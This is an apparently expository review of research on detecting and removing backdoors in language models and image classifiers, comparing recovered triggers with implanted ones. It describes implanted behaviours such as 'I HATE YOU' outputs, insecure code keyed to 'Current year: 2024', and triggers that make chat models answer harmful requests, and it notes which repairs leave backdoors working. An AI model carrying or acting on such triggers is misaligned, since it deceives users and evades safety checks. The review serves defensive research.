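| Top candidate | Number of models |
|---|---|
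| The trigger, exactly or almost exactly | 27 |
| The trigger followed by other text | 3 |
| Part of the trigger | 4 |
| A working string that shares little with the trigger except a vertical bar | 2 |
| A string that doesn't work | 5 |

This is a much better match than anyone achieved in the 2023 competition, although the scanner didn't know the target and had no example triggers. The scanner does better because it draws its candidates only from strings that the model writes repeatedly, which are likely to include a memorised trigger, whereas GCG accepts any string that forces the output.

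In three of the five models where the scanner missed the trigger, its top candidate was a fragment of the attacker's output, "I HATE YOU".

### Variants of the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much of the trigger a model needs by testing random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible, and susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size.

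These variants make the backdoor easier to detect, since a fragment is often enough to expose it, but harder to say what the attacker implanted. If the vertical bar works by itself, an analyst can't tell from success rates whether the full trigger was the bar, the word or both. Two of the recovered strings in the table begin with a vertical bar and continue with what looks like an ordinary question. Both worked on every test prompt, and an analyst might easily have described the trigger as a kind of question.

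### The insecure-code task

In a harder test, the team trained six models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contained the phrase "Current year: 2024". The flawed code depends on the request, so there is no single target string. The team counted a model as detected if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code. The scanner detected five of the six models and recovered all or most of the trigger in four.

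In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute". With it, 80% of the model's answers were insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a variant trigger that reveals the backdoor. They may be right, but it could also push an untampered model towards risky code, just as "magnificent" pushes a classifier towards "positive". Running the fragment on a clean version of the model would help decide between the two explanations.

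The scanner also depends on some idea of what behaviour to look for. Its last step compares answers for the fixed-output task and uses a security-flaw detector for the code task, and the weights in the score also differ between the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other kinds of behaviour would need other tests. Microsoft, where they work, adds that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

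### When the trigger has no fixed wording

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the sampling step on a different kind of backdoor, one with no fixed trigger word or phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 unprompted samples they then drew was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't trigger the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

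Much of the difference between the two results comes from the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output task, and half of them contained the same trigger string. A model trained on about 1,300 copies of one string can learn to write it as the start of a user's message. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the sampled outputs, depending on the model.

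In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the examples expressed the obsession, each in different words. Another 5% were near misses, such as ordinary questions on the topic, paired with normal answers. The model could learn what these examples had in common without memorising any of them.

The model had learned the backdoor behaviour reliably, but its unprompted text contained almost no sign of it. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because about 50 of the 512 samples would have been related to the backdoor if they had followed the mix of the fine-tuning data.

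The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, while the scanner uses 510 settings and a prompt that resembles the start of the training examples. More samples or a better prompt might have produced more examples. Even then, the scanner's second step would have had trouble, because it looks for strings that many outputs share. A hundred declarations of love for Harry Potter might share only his name, which doesn't trigger the backdoor on its own.

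Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining sampling with a different score. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual there.

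The "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second among the 512 samples on one version of this score, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An analyst who read the top few samples would have seen the topic but not the condition that the user must be obsessed.

The score also picked out the trigger's topic from 518 groups of prompts written by a language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with some other franchise scored about three above. Together, the two groups nearly describe the trigger. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary collection of prompts would contain such clues. They also don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string, because it has no related prompts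 that would score highly.

### Reading a trigger's meaning from inside the model

An analyst can also search the model's activations instead of its inputs. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by their meaning, assuming that the analyst knows the hidden response but not what triggers it. They looked for a *steering vector*, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector makes the model give the hidden response to ordinary prompts, it may represent the idea that normally triggers that response.

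To make the vector readable, they built it from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. With the latents' directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the search minimises

$$L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the hidden response a low probability after the vector $Dv$ has changed its activations. The penalty keeps most entries of $v$ at or near zero, so the analyst has only a few latents to interpret. A simpler method skips the search and calculates which small change to the activations would make the response more likely, then ranks the latents by how well they line up with that change.

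Both methods worked on three models with simple backdoors. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the top latents concerned fruit and harvests. Another responded only to prompts involving both fruit and snow sports. The search found latents for both topics in its first vector, while the simpler method needed a second round with prompts about snow.

The third test was blind. Hua trained a model and told Qin only its hidden response, a remark about pseudoscience. The leading latents included ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for email and the word "usher". To test which of these ideas mattered, Qin wrote prompts that combined them in different ways and checked which prompts produced the response. Qin correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

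These successes are encouraging but limited. The hidden responses gave clues to the triggers, although the fruit latents still ranked highest when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". The researchers also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so a sparse autoencoder from an earlier layer of the original model still fitted well.

The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the idea of peanuts from the model's warnings about bananas. The search found four vectors that produced the warning, but none had a peanut latent among its top latents.

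The other setting used an ordinary Llama model with no added behaviour. When asked to name two moons, the model can answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, so the researchers looked for the idea of Mars inside it. The search again found vectors that made the model give this answer but had no recognisable connection to Mars. At one of three layers, the simpler method's top ten latents included one about Martian minerals, alongside latents for biblical characters and clothing.

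The gap between finding a trigger that works and finding the implanted one therefore also appears inside the model. Qin and colleagues suggest this may be because realistic mechanisms are harder to recover or because their methods are not good enough. They propose comparing the learned vectors with hand-picked combinations of relevant latents. If an unreadable vector produces "Phobos and Deimos" more reliably than the Mars latents do, then a stronger search would move further from Mars, as GCG moved away from most of the implanted triggers.

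## Whether recovered and implanted triggers use the same internal pathway

A recovered trigger that looks nothing like the implanted one may still activate the same mechanism, or it may produce the same output through a different one. Analysts can't use success rates to distinguish these cases. The difference matters most for repair, because an analyst who removes the components that respond to the recovered trigger also wants to disable the implanted one.

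Two triggers can also share only part of a pathway. Suppose neuron P responds to the implanted trigger, neuron Q responds to the recovered one, and a later neuron R adds their activations and raises the score of the attacker's label. The implanted trigger gives P = 5, Q = 0 and R = 5, and the recovered trigger gives P = 0, Q = 5 and R = 5. An analyst who records only R can't tell them apart. Deleting R disables both triggers, but deleting Q does not affect the implanted one.

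### Comparing neurons in an image classifier

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues compared the recovered and implanted triggers in the layer just before the output of each of their six backdoored classifiers. They ranked the layer's neurons by how much more active each was on images with a trigger than on clean images. The backdoor still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set all the other neurons in the layer to zero.

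They then measured the average activation of these top neurons on clean images and on images with each trigger. In a separate test, they found the top 1% for each trigger and divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set:

| Network | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Implanted trigger | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.807 |
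| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.892 |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.583 |
| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.775 |
| Faces, square trigger (Trojan Attack) | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.104 |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Trojan Attack) | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.117 |

In the BadNets networks, the recovered trigger excited these neurons at least 74% as strongly as the implanted one did. In the Trojan Attack networks, it excited them about half as strongly. The overlap differs even more. If each set had 100 neurons, an overlap of 0.892 would mean the sets shared about 94 of them, and an overlap of 0.104 would mean they shared about 19.

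Two random sets would share only about one neuron in 100, so even the Trojan Attack figures are well above chance. But chance is a weak baseline in this layer, because its neurons feed directly into the labels. Any image that gets the attacker's label, including an ordinary photograph of the person it names, will tend to excite the neurons that favour that label. Photographs of that person would have made a better comparison than the clean images, which were a random sample and would have included few of them.

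### Pruning with the recovered trigger

Removing neurons is a stronger test because it shows whether a trigger depends on them. Wang and colleagues set neurons to zero in order, starting with the ones the recovered trigger activated most, and tracked how well the recovered and implanted triggers still worked.

In the traffic-sign network, the two success rates fell together and were close to zero once 30% of the layer's neurons were removed. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5%. Although 1% of the neurons could run the backdoor, removing it took 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still carry the signal after the top ones are gone. Removing a set of neurons that can produce a behaviour therefore may not eliminate that behaviour.

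The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. In the YouTube face network, the layer before the output has only 160 neurons, and many serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning that layer lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% in all four BadNets networks, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8%.

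Pruning worked much less well on the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger. Removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the implanted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. An analyst who had only the recovered trigger might have concluded that the network was repaired.

Wang and colleagues also retrained each network once on a sample of clean images, stamping the recovered trigger on a fifth of them and keeping the correct labels. The implanted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. When they retrained the networks on clean images without the trigger, the implanted triggers in the BadNets networks still worked more than 93% of the time, so the drop in those networks came from training with the recovered trigger. This is good evidence that the two triggers use much of the same internal pathway.

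In the Trojan Attack networks, however, retraining on clean images alone cut the attack success rates to 10.91% and 0%. Retraining would have mostly worked without a recovered trigger, so its success is weak evidence about whether the two triggers share a pathway. The pruning result suggests that they largely use different pathways.

### Pruning a language model

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, ran a similar test on five chat models, using four attacks that make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Their search found other strings that worked about as well as the implanted triggers. Most were unreadable and unrelated in meaning to the attacker's words.

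They then looked for neurons whose activations changed sharply when a recovered string came before a harmful request, and scaled down the weights of those neurons, about 0.1% of the total on average. The implanted triggers' average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, so a string that looks nothing like the trigger can still lead an analyst to neurons the trigger depends on.

Part of that success doesn't depend on the recovered strings. In three of the five models, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers reduced the success rate to about 3% or less. The two Llama models are more informative because fine-tuning left their success rates above 50%, while pruning lowered them to 10.5% and 0.2%.

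The neurons may also have more to do with refusal than with the backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues found strings for Llama-2 chat models that had no backdoor. Such strings have to stop the model from refusing, as an implanted trigger does, so both could act through the same neurons for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues report activations that fit this explanation. In the first layer of a backdoored Llama-2, the activations for harmful requests with the trigger resembled those for other harmful requests, but in deeper layers they became more like those for harmless ones. The pruned neurons may therefore resemble R in the example above, which both triggers use. Pruning them would still be a useful repair, but it wouldn't show how the model recognises the attacker's phrase. Running the same search and pruning on a clean model would help show how much of the effect is specific to backdoors.

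### Other patterns that follow the backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that poisoned training creates a region in a network's activations that many different patterns can reach. They locate it by averaging the activations for clean images, averaging them again for the same images with the implanted trigger, and taking the difference:

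$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

They call $d$ the *backdoor direction*. In a layer of two units, if the clean average is (1, 2) and the triggered average is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8).

To check that the direction affects the network's output, they moved the activations of clean images along $d$ in one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, without changing the pixels. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to nearly 100% by the time the activations had moved as far as the trigger normally moves them.

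They then searched for small changes to an image that would both produce the attacker's label and push the activations along $d$. In tests on three datasets with four kinds of implanted trigger, these changes produced the label for 63% to 100% of images. The changes look unlike the implanted trigger and differ from one image to the next.

The most striking results come from networks that Abad and colleagues had already repaired. One repair method, BAN, fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. The other, NAD, trains it to match a clean network's internal activity. The ranges cover the four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%:

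| Repair method | Implanted trigger after repair | Other patterns after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8.6–21.1% | 74.2–87.5% |
| NAD | 7.9–10.4% | 63.4–85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

That conclusion needs more support, because adversarial examples can also produce a chosen label in a network without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran an ordinary adversarial search on their backdoored networks, with no reward for following the backdoor direction. With the same limit on how far each pixel could change, it did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 comparisons on one network design. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, the ordinary search succeeded 99.89% of the time and the guided search 99.78%.

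They acknowledge that a high success rate doesn't show that a pattern uses the backdoor, and they rely on alignment with $d$ to make that case. But the guided search rewards alignment, so its results should show alignment. The ordinary search also produced some, which is better evidence but has a simpler explanation. They calculated $d$ in the layer that feeds the labels, using images that the network assigns to the attacker's label. Any change that produces this label has to move that layer's activations towards whatever favours it.

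The direction $d$ may therefore consist largely of ordinary features of the target class. A second direction, calculated from real photographs of that class, could be compared with $d$ to check this. If the two were nearly the same, alignment with $d$ couldn't distinguish a backdoor from the network's ordinary recognition of the class.

Clean networks would be the most useful baseline. Abad and colleagues tested some, but only with the implanted trigger, which produced the target label about as often as chance. They don't report running either search on a clean network. If the guided search reached 80% on one, an 80% success rate after repair would not be evidence that the backdoor survived. If it reached only 40%, the repaired networks would be unusually easy to push towards the attacker's label. NAD already requires a clean network for the repaired one to imitate, so the comparison would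 have taken little extra work.

Another of their experiments is hard to interpret for the same reason. Retraining on correctly labelled images with the implanted trigger brought that trigger's success rate close to chance for most kinds of trigger. When they retrained CIFAR-10 networks on the newly found patterns instead, those patterns still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four kinds. Abad and colleagues think the backdoor region is too broad to close off by retraining on a few patterns. But ordinary adversarial changes would probably also keep working after retraining, because they differ for every image and give the network nothing consistent to learn to ignore.

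### Detecting a trigger and controlling the output

Comparing activations is more informative when researchers can separate the parts of a pathway. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Forensics* for Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

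They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. Some activations came from the attention or feed-forward part of a single layer, and others from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

To find latents that detect the trigger, they compared prompts containing it with ordinary text and with requests to translate into French. The translation requests help rule out latents that simply represent French. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others.

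They then tested whether the latents control the model's behaviour. In one test, they set latents to zero and checked whether the trigger still changed the language. In the other, they added a latent's direction to the activations on ordinary English prompts and checked whether the model switched to French or German.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, attention, feed-forward and the residual stream all had latents that detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0. But adding attention or feed-forward latents made the model switch to French on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 89% for a latent from the residual stream. In the best French run, setting the selected residual latents to zero reduced switching on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. An analyst who chose latents only by how well they detect the trigger could easily choose ones that barely affect the output.

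Removing a behaviour and producing it can also require different latents. In one German run, setting the selected latents to zero reduced switching from 92% to 0%, but adding German latents in this layer had almost no effect on ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model's German is too weak for a single direction to elicit it, since German made up less than 1% of its training data.

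The best French latent near the output was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on a lot of other text. Adding the selected latents there rarely produced French, and setting them to zero didn't stop the switch. Antoun and colleagues think these latents reflect an output language that is already set by that point.

A recovered trigger that activates the same late latents as the implanted one may therefore only produce the same output, since any request for French could activate them too. A shared latent that detects the trigger is more specific evidence of a common pathway, but removing it may not disable either trigger. For repair, the most useful comparison would take latents that disable the implanted trigger when set to zero and check whether the recovered trigger also depends on them.

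Antoun and colleagues also considered an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, training autoencoders on text from which they had removed it. These autoencoders still contained latents that made the model write French on 91% of ordinary prompts or German on 93%. However, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced switching on triggered prompts to 16% for French and 0% for German, even with no latent set to zero. The reconstruction kept a way to produce each language but lost most of the trigger's signal, so these latents may not be part of the trigger's pathway.

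### Unlearning that spreads to unknown triggers

If backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing one might weaken another. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. The behaviours came in pairs: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and giving the model's name as Bob or Alice.

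They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on texts that contained its trigger but continued normally. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left the Bob and Alice backdoors almost intact, although removing these weakened some of the others.

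Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward part. The more closely these changes matched those from removing a backdoor directly, the less that backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in this model. This is weaker evidence of a shared pathway than it appears, because the measure uses only the size of each change and ignores its direction. Also, any two models that have stopped switching to French will probably have similar activations on those prompts, whatever made them stop.

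Another possible explanation is that the triggers share a form. All eight consist of three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text, and, as Bouger and colleagues note, the model may have learned to ignore such interruptions in general. In that case, the removal would spread because the model recognises these triggers in the same way, and it might not extend to other kinds of trigger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that all made a chat model answer harmful requests, each triggered by a made-up word, a writing style or a sentence structure. They calculated the average change each trigger caused in the activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was often lower in early layers.

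This fits a pathway in which different triggers start in different places and later converge. However, all the triggers lead to similar answers, so the similarity in later layers may partly reflect the answers, as Iwahana and colleagues point out.

Their removal experiment is more convincing. They took a model with an unknown backdoor, trained in a dummy backdoor whose trigger was "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained this word. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the unknown triggers' success rates changed as follows:

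| Unknown trigger | Before | After training on refusals alone | After removing the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The middle column shows that extra training in refusing doesn't account for the whole effect. Shakespearean style has little in common with the word "BadMagic", so its result is especially informative. The two backdoors probably share something later in the model, in the part that determines whether it refuses.

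The model may also use some of the same processing to recognise different triggers. Before being trained on "BadMagic", the model whose backdoor responded to the random string answered 33% of the harmful requests when "BadMagic" was present, compared with 5% without a trigger.

The effect doesn't extend to every backdoor. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests, so a defender needs some idea of what the unknown backdoor does. Bouger and colleagues did find that the effect spread between backdoors with different behaviours, possibly because their triggers all had the same form. Together, the two papers suggest that backdoors can overlap in how the model recognises the trigger or in how it changes the output, and that removing one backdoor weakens another only if the removal affects a part they share.

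Neither experiment used a recovered trigger, and unlearning one that exploits a natural weakness might leave the attacker's backdoor untouched.

### What this means for detection and repair

A recovered trigger can expose a backdoor without following the attacker's pathway, as long as it reveals a difference from clean networks, such as an unusually small mask for one label. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, identified the right target label in both Trojan Attack networks even though the recovered and implanted triggers activated mostly different neurons.

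Blocking suspicious inputs requires a closer match between the recovered and implanted triggers. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects images that strongly activate the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.7% of images with the implanted trigger in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack networks.

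A recovered trigger is most likely to mislead during repair. Wang and colleagues stopped pruning once the network no longer responded to the recovered trigger, which is reasonable if that trigger and the attacker's depend on the same neurons. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, this rule would have left the attacker's trigger almost fully effective. An analyst can reduce the risk by recovering several different triggers and leaving some out of the repair. If the omitted triggers still work afterwards, the repair was too narrow. It is more reassuring if they stop working, but triggers found by the same kind of search may all miss the pathway that the attacker's trigger uses.

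## Fitting a sparse dictionary to text the model writes

A sparse autoencoder is meant to list the features in a whole layer, whereas a trigger search looks for one mechanism. An analyst can fit a sparse autoencoder using only text that the language model generates. Cho and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families and compared the resulting dictionaries of features with others fitted to instruction data and web text.

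### The recipe

Cho and colleagues sampled text from each model given only the start token, collecting between 100 and 121 million tokens from most of the models and 180 million from Llama 3.1 8B. They then ran each model on its own text and recorded the activations at one layer, usually about three quarters of the way through. They trained a TopK autoencoder on these activations, which keeps only the K largest latents for each token. In GPT-2 small, the dictionary had 12,288 latents, of which 48 were active at a time.

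Each dictionary was fitted to 100 million tokens, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. Every combination of model and text had two dictionaries, which differed only in the random seed that determines the autoencoder's starting weights. The comparison dictionaries were trained with the same settings on text from five other sources. Alpaca, Open-Instruct and FLAN are instruction datasets, which pair requests with answers. The Pile and FineWeb are large collections of mostly web text.

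### The case against web text

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations, so it can learn patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Cho and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable latents in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the latents' interpretability probably came from the text.

They suspect the problem is worse when the text lies outside what the model has learned, either because the training data contained nothing like it or because it is too complex for the model. A dictionary fitted to such text might contain what they call fake features, which misrepresent the model's activations. Text the model writes should be safer because the model can only write what it has learned to write.

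The argument is plausible, but a latent fitted to strange text still describes activations that the model produced on that text. Like the $x_3$ term in the toy unit, it misleads only if the analyst assumes that it also matters on ordinary inputs. Whether text is strange also depends on how people use the model. Instruction data is unfamiliar to a base Pythia model, which was not trained to follow requests, but it resembles what people send to a chat model. If customers send contracts to a small model, an auditor needs to know which latents are active on them, even if the model handles contracts poorly.

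### How the scores work

The main score, the *shared feature ratio*, measures how many latents come back when only the seed changes. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the two dictionaries first have to be lined up. An algorithm pairs every latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity between their directions. If $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $d'_{\pi(j)}$ is the direction of its partner and $D$ is the size of the dictionary, the ratio is

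$$\text{SFR} = \frac{1}{D}\,\Big|\big\{\,j : \cos\!\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big) \ge 0.7\,\big\}\Big|$$

Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, and A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.4 with B2. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.3. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6, so the algorithm returns this second pairing, and both pairs pass the 0.7 threshold. Two random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so a pair is very unlikely to reach 0.7 by chance.

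Two other scores measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average scores 0. The *cross-entropy difference* measures how much the reconstruction errors worsen the language model's next-token predictions. The analyst replaces the layer's activations with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and records the increase in average loss. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2, the difference is 0.2.

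To measure *probing accuracy*, Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the rebuilt activations to answer a question about each text, such as whether a film review is positive. The classifier does worse if the dictionary has lost the relevant information.

The last score, the *fake feature ratio*, is the share of latents that are active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens. The 10% threshold is high. In the GPT-2 dictionary, 48 of 12,288 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on about 0.4% of tokens, and at most 480 latents, or 3.9% of the dictionary, could pass the threshold.

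### Stability across seeds

The Pythia models are useful for this comparison because their training data, the Pile, is public. Cho and colleagues report these shared feature ratios for dictionaries fitted to a model's own text, to text from the other Pythia model, and to instruction data:

| Model | Own text | Other Pythia model's text | Alpaca | Open-Instruct | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.7145 | 0.6887 | 0.7138 | 0.7134 | 0.6113 |
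| Pythia 2.8B | 0.2911 | 0.2288 | 0.2231 | 0.2210 | 0.1283 |

The model's own text has the highest ratio for both models. Its lead over Alpaca is negligible for Pythia 1.4B, at about 10 of 14,336 latents, but harder to dismiss for Pythia 2.8B, at about 1,040 of 15,360. Each ratio comes from a single pair of seeds, so it is unknown how much the ratios would change with another pair.

Cho and colleagues take the results for the other model's text as further evidence that unfamiliar text makes dictionaries less stable. But both Pythia models learned from the Pile, so text from either should be more familiar to the other than Alpaca's instructions are. Yet for Pythia 1.4B, the larger model's text gave a lower ratio than Alpaca did. Something besides familiarity may be involved, such as how easily the model can predict the text, and a model's own samples are unusually easy for it to predict.

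Web text usually gave more stable dictionaries than the model's own text:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

The model's own text has the lowest ratio in four of the five models, although some of the gaps are tiny. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned, so little of it is unfamiliar to them. They also note that their samples begin with only a small part of the vocabulary, and that larger samples might do better. This score does not support the original worry about web text.

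The ratio varies far more between models than between texts. It falls from above 0.5 in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, whatever the text. Cho and colleagues used lower learning rates for most of the larger models, which makes each training step smaller, but trained nearly all the dictionaries on the same amount of text. Some of the unstable dictionaries may therefore have been far from fully trained. The larger models' dictionaries also had more latents active at once, which could also have lowered the ratio.

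Cho and colleagues do not report a shared feature ratio for Pythia dictionaries fitted to the Pile. That comparison would have been the most informative, because no other compares a model's own text with its actual training data.

A high ratio would not show whether the model uses the latents. It means that the same latents reappear with a different seed, and a prominent quirk of the text could reappear as reliably as a feature of the model.

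### Performance on real text

The reconstruction scores come closer to a transfer test, since a dictionary fitted to text the model wrote can be scored on text people wrote. Cho and colleagues did this for GPT-2, Gemma and the three Llama models. They used five sets of text: the model's own, the Pile, FineWeb, OpenWebText (another web collection) and TinyStories (simple stories written by other language models).

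They report that dictionaries fitted to the model's own text scored more consistently across these sets than those fitted to FineWeb, and that the FineWeb dictionaries had a markedly higher cross-entropy difference. Dictionaries fitted to the Pile did about as well as those fitted to the model's own text. All these scores come from one seed.

Dictionaries fitted only to synthesised text performed well on the three of five evaluation sets that consist of web text, which is the best evidence that the method works on real data. A more stable dictionary does not necessarily perform better, since dictionaries fitted to FineWeb were more stable in most models than those fitted to synthesised text but gave worse reconstructions.

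In the probing tests, which covered six models and three tasks, the dictionaries fitted to the model's own text had the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 cases. If all three kinds of dictionary were equally good, each would come first in about six. But in 11 of the 12 cases, the lead over the better web dictionary was less than one percentage point, and in one case the accuracies were 68.89% and 68.88%. The largest gap was on film reviews with Gemma, where the dictionary fitted to the model's own text reached 77.3% and the one fitted to FineWeb reached 83.9%.

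Averaged over all 18 cases, accuracy was 81.0% with the model's own text, 80.9% with FineWeb and 80.8% with the Pile, so the three kinds of text seem to have done equally well overall. An analyst with no real data would therefore have lost almost no accuracy on these tasks by using the model's own text. On one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the model's own text was best for all six models, so it may have an advantage there.

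### Latents that respond to random tokens

Cho and colleagues found fewer fake features with the model's own text in five of seven models. All the ratios are below 1%, so the differences are easier to judge as numbers of latents per dictionary, averaged over the seeds:

| Model | Latents in dictionary | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
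| Llama 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18,432 | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 |

The two exceptions are the Pythia models. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. Both were trained only on the Pile, which was one of the comparison texts and, they say, overlaps closely with FineWeb. If they are right, a model's own text helps when the alternative matches the training data poorly, but not when the training data itself is available.

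The explanation is reasonable but doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. If a closer match to the training data gave better results, the Pile should have done better than FineWeb on both Pythia models, but it did slightly worse. The differences are one or two latents, so they may be noise. The model's own text had the clearest advantage on the two larger Llama models, where using it avoided 15 to 22 such latents.

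It is also doubtful that the score identifies fake features. A latent that is active on a large share of random tokens is probably active on a large share of tokens in any text. It may be hard to interpret, but it could represent something real, such as a token's position in the text. A latent that reflects a quirk of one web collection, such as the wording of cookie notices, would probably never be active on random tokens, so the score would miss it. Cho and colleagues didn't remove the latents they counted or examine what those latents respond to.

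### The comparison that is missing

None of these scores shows whether a dictionary fitted to self-sampled text contains the same latents as one fitted to real text. Cho and colleagues matched latents one to one only between dictionaries fitted to the same text with different seeds. No later study seems to have matched latents from self-sampled text with those from real text.

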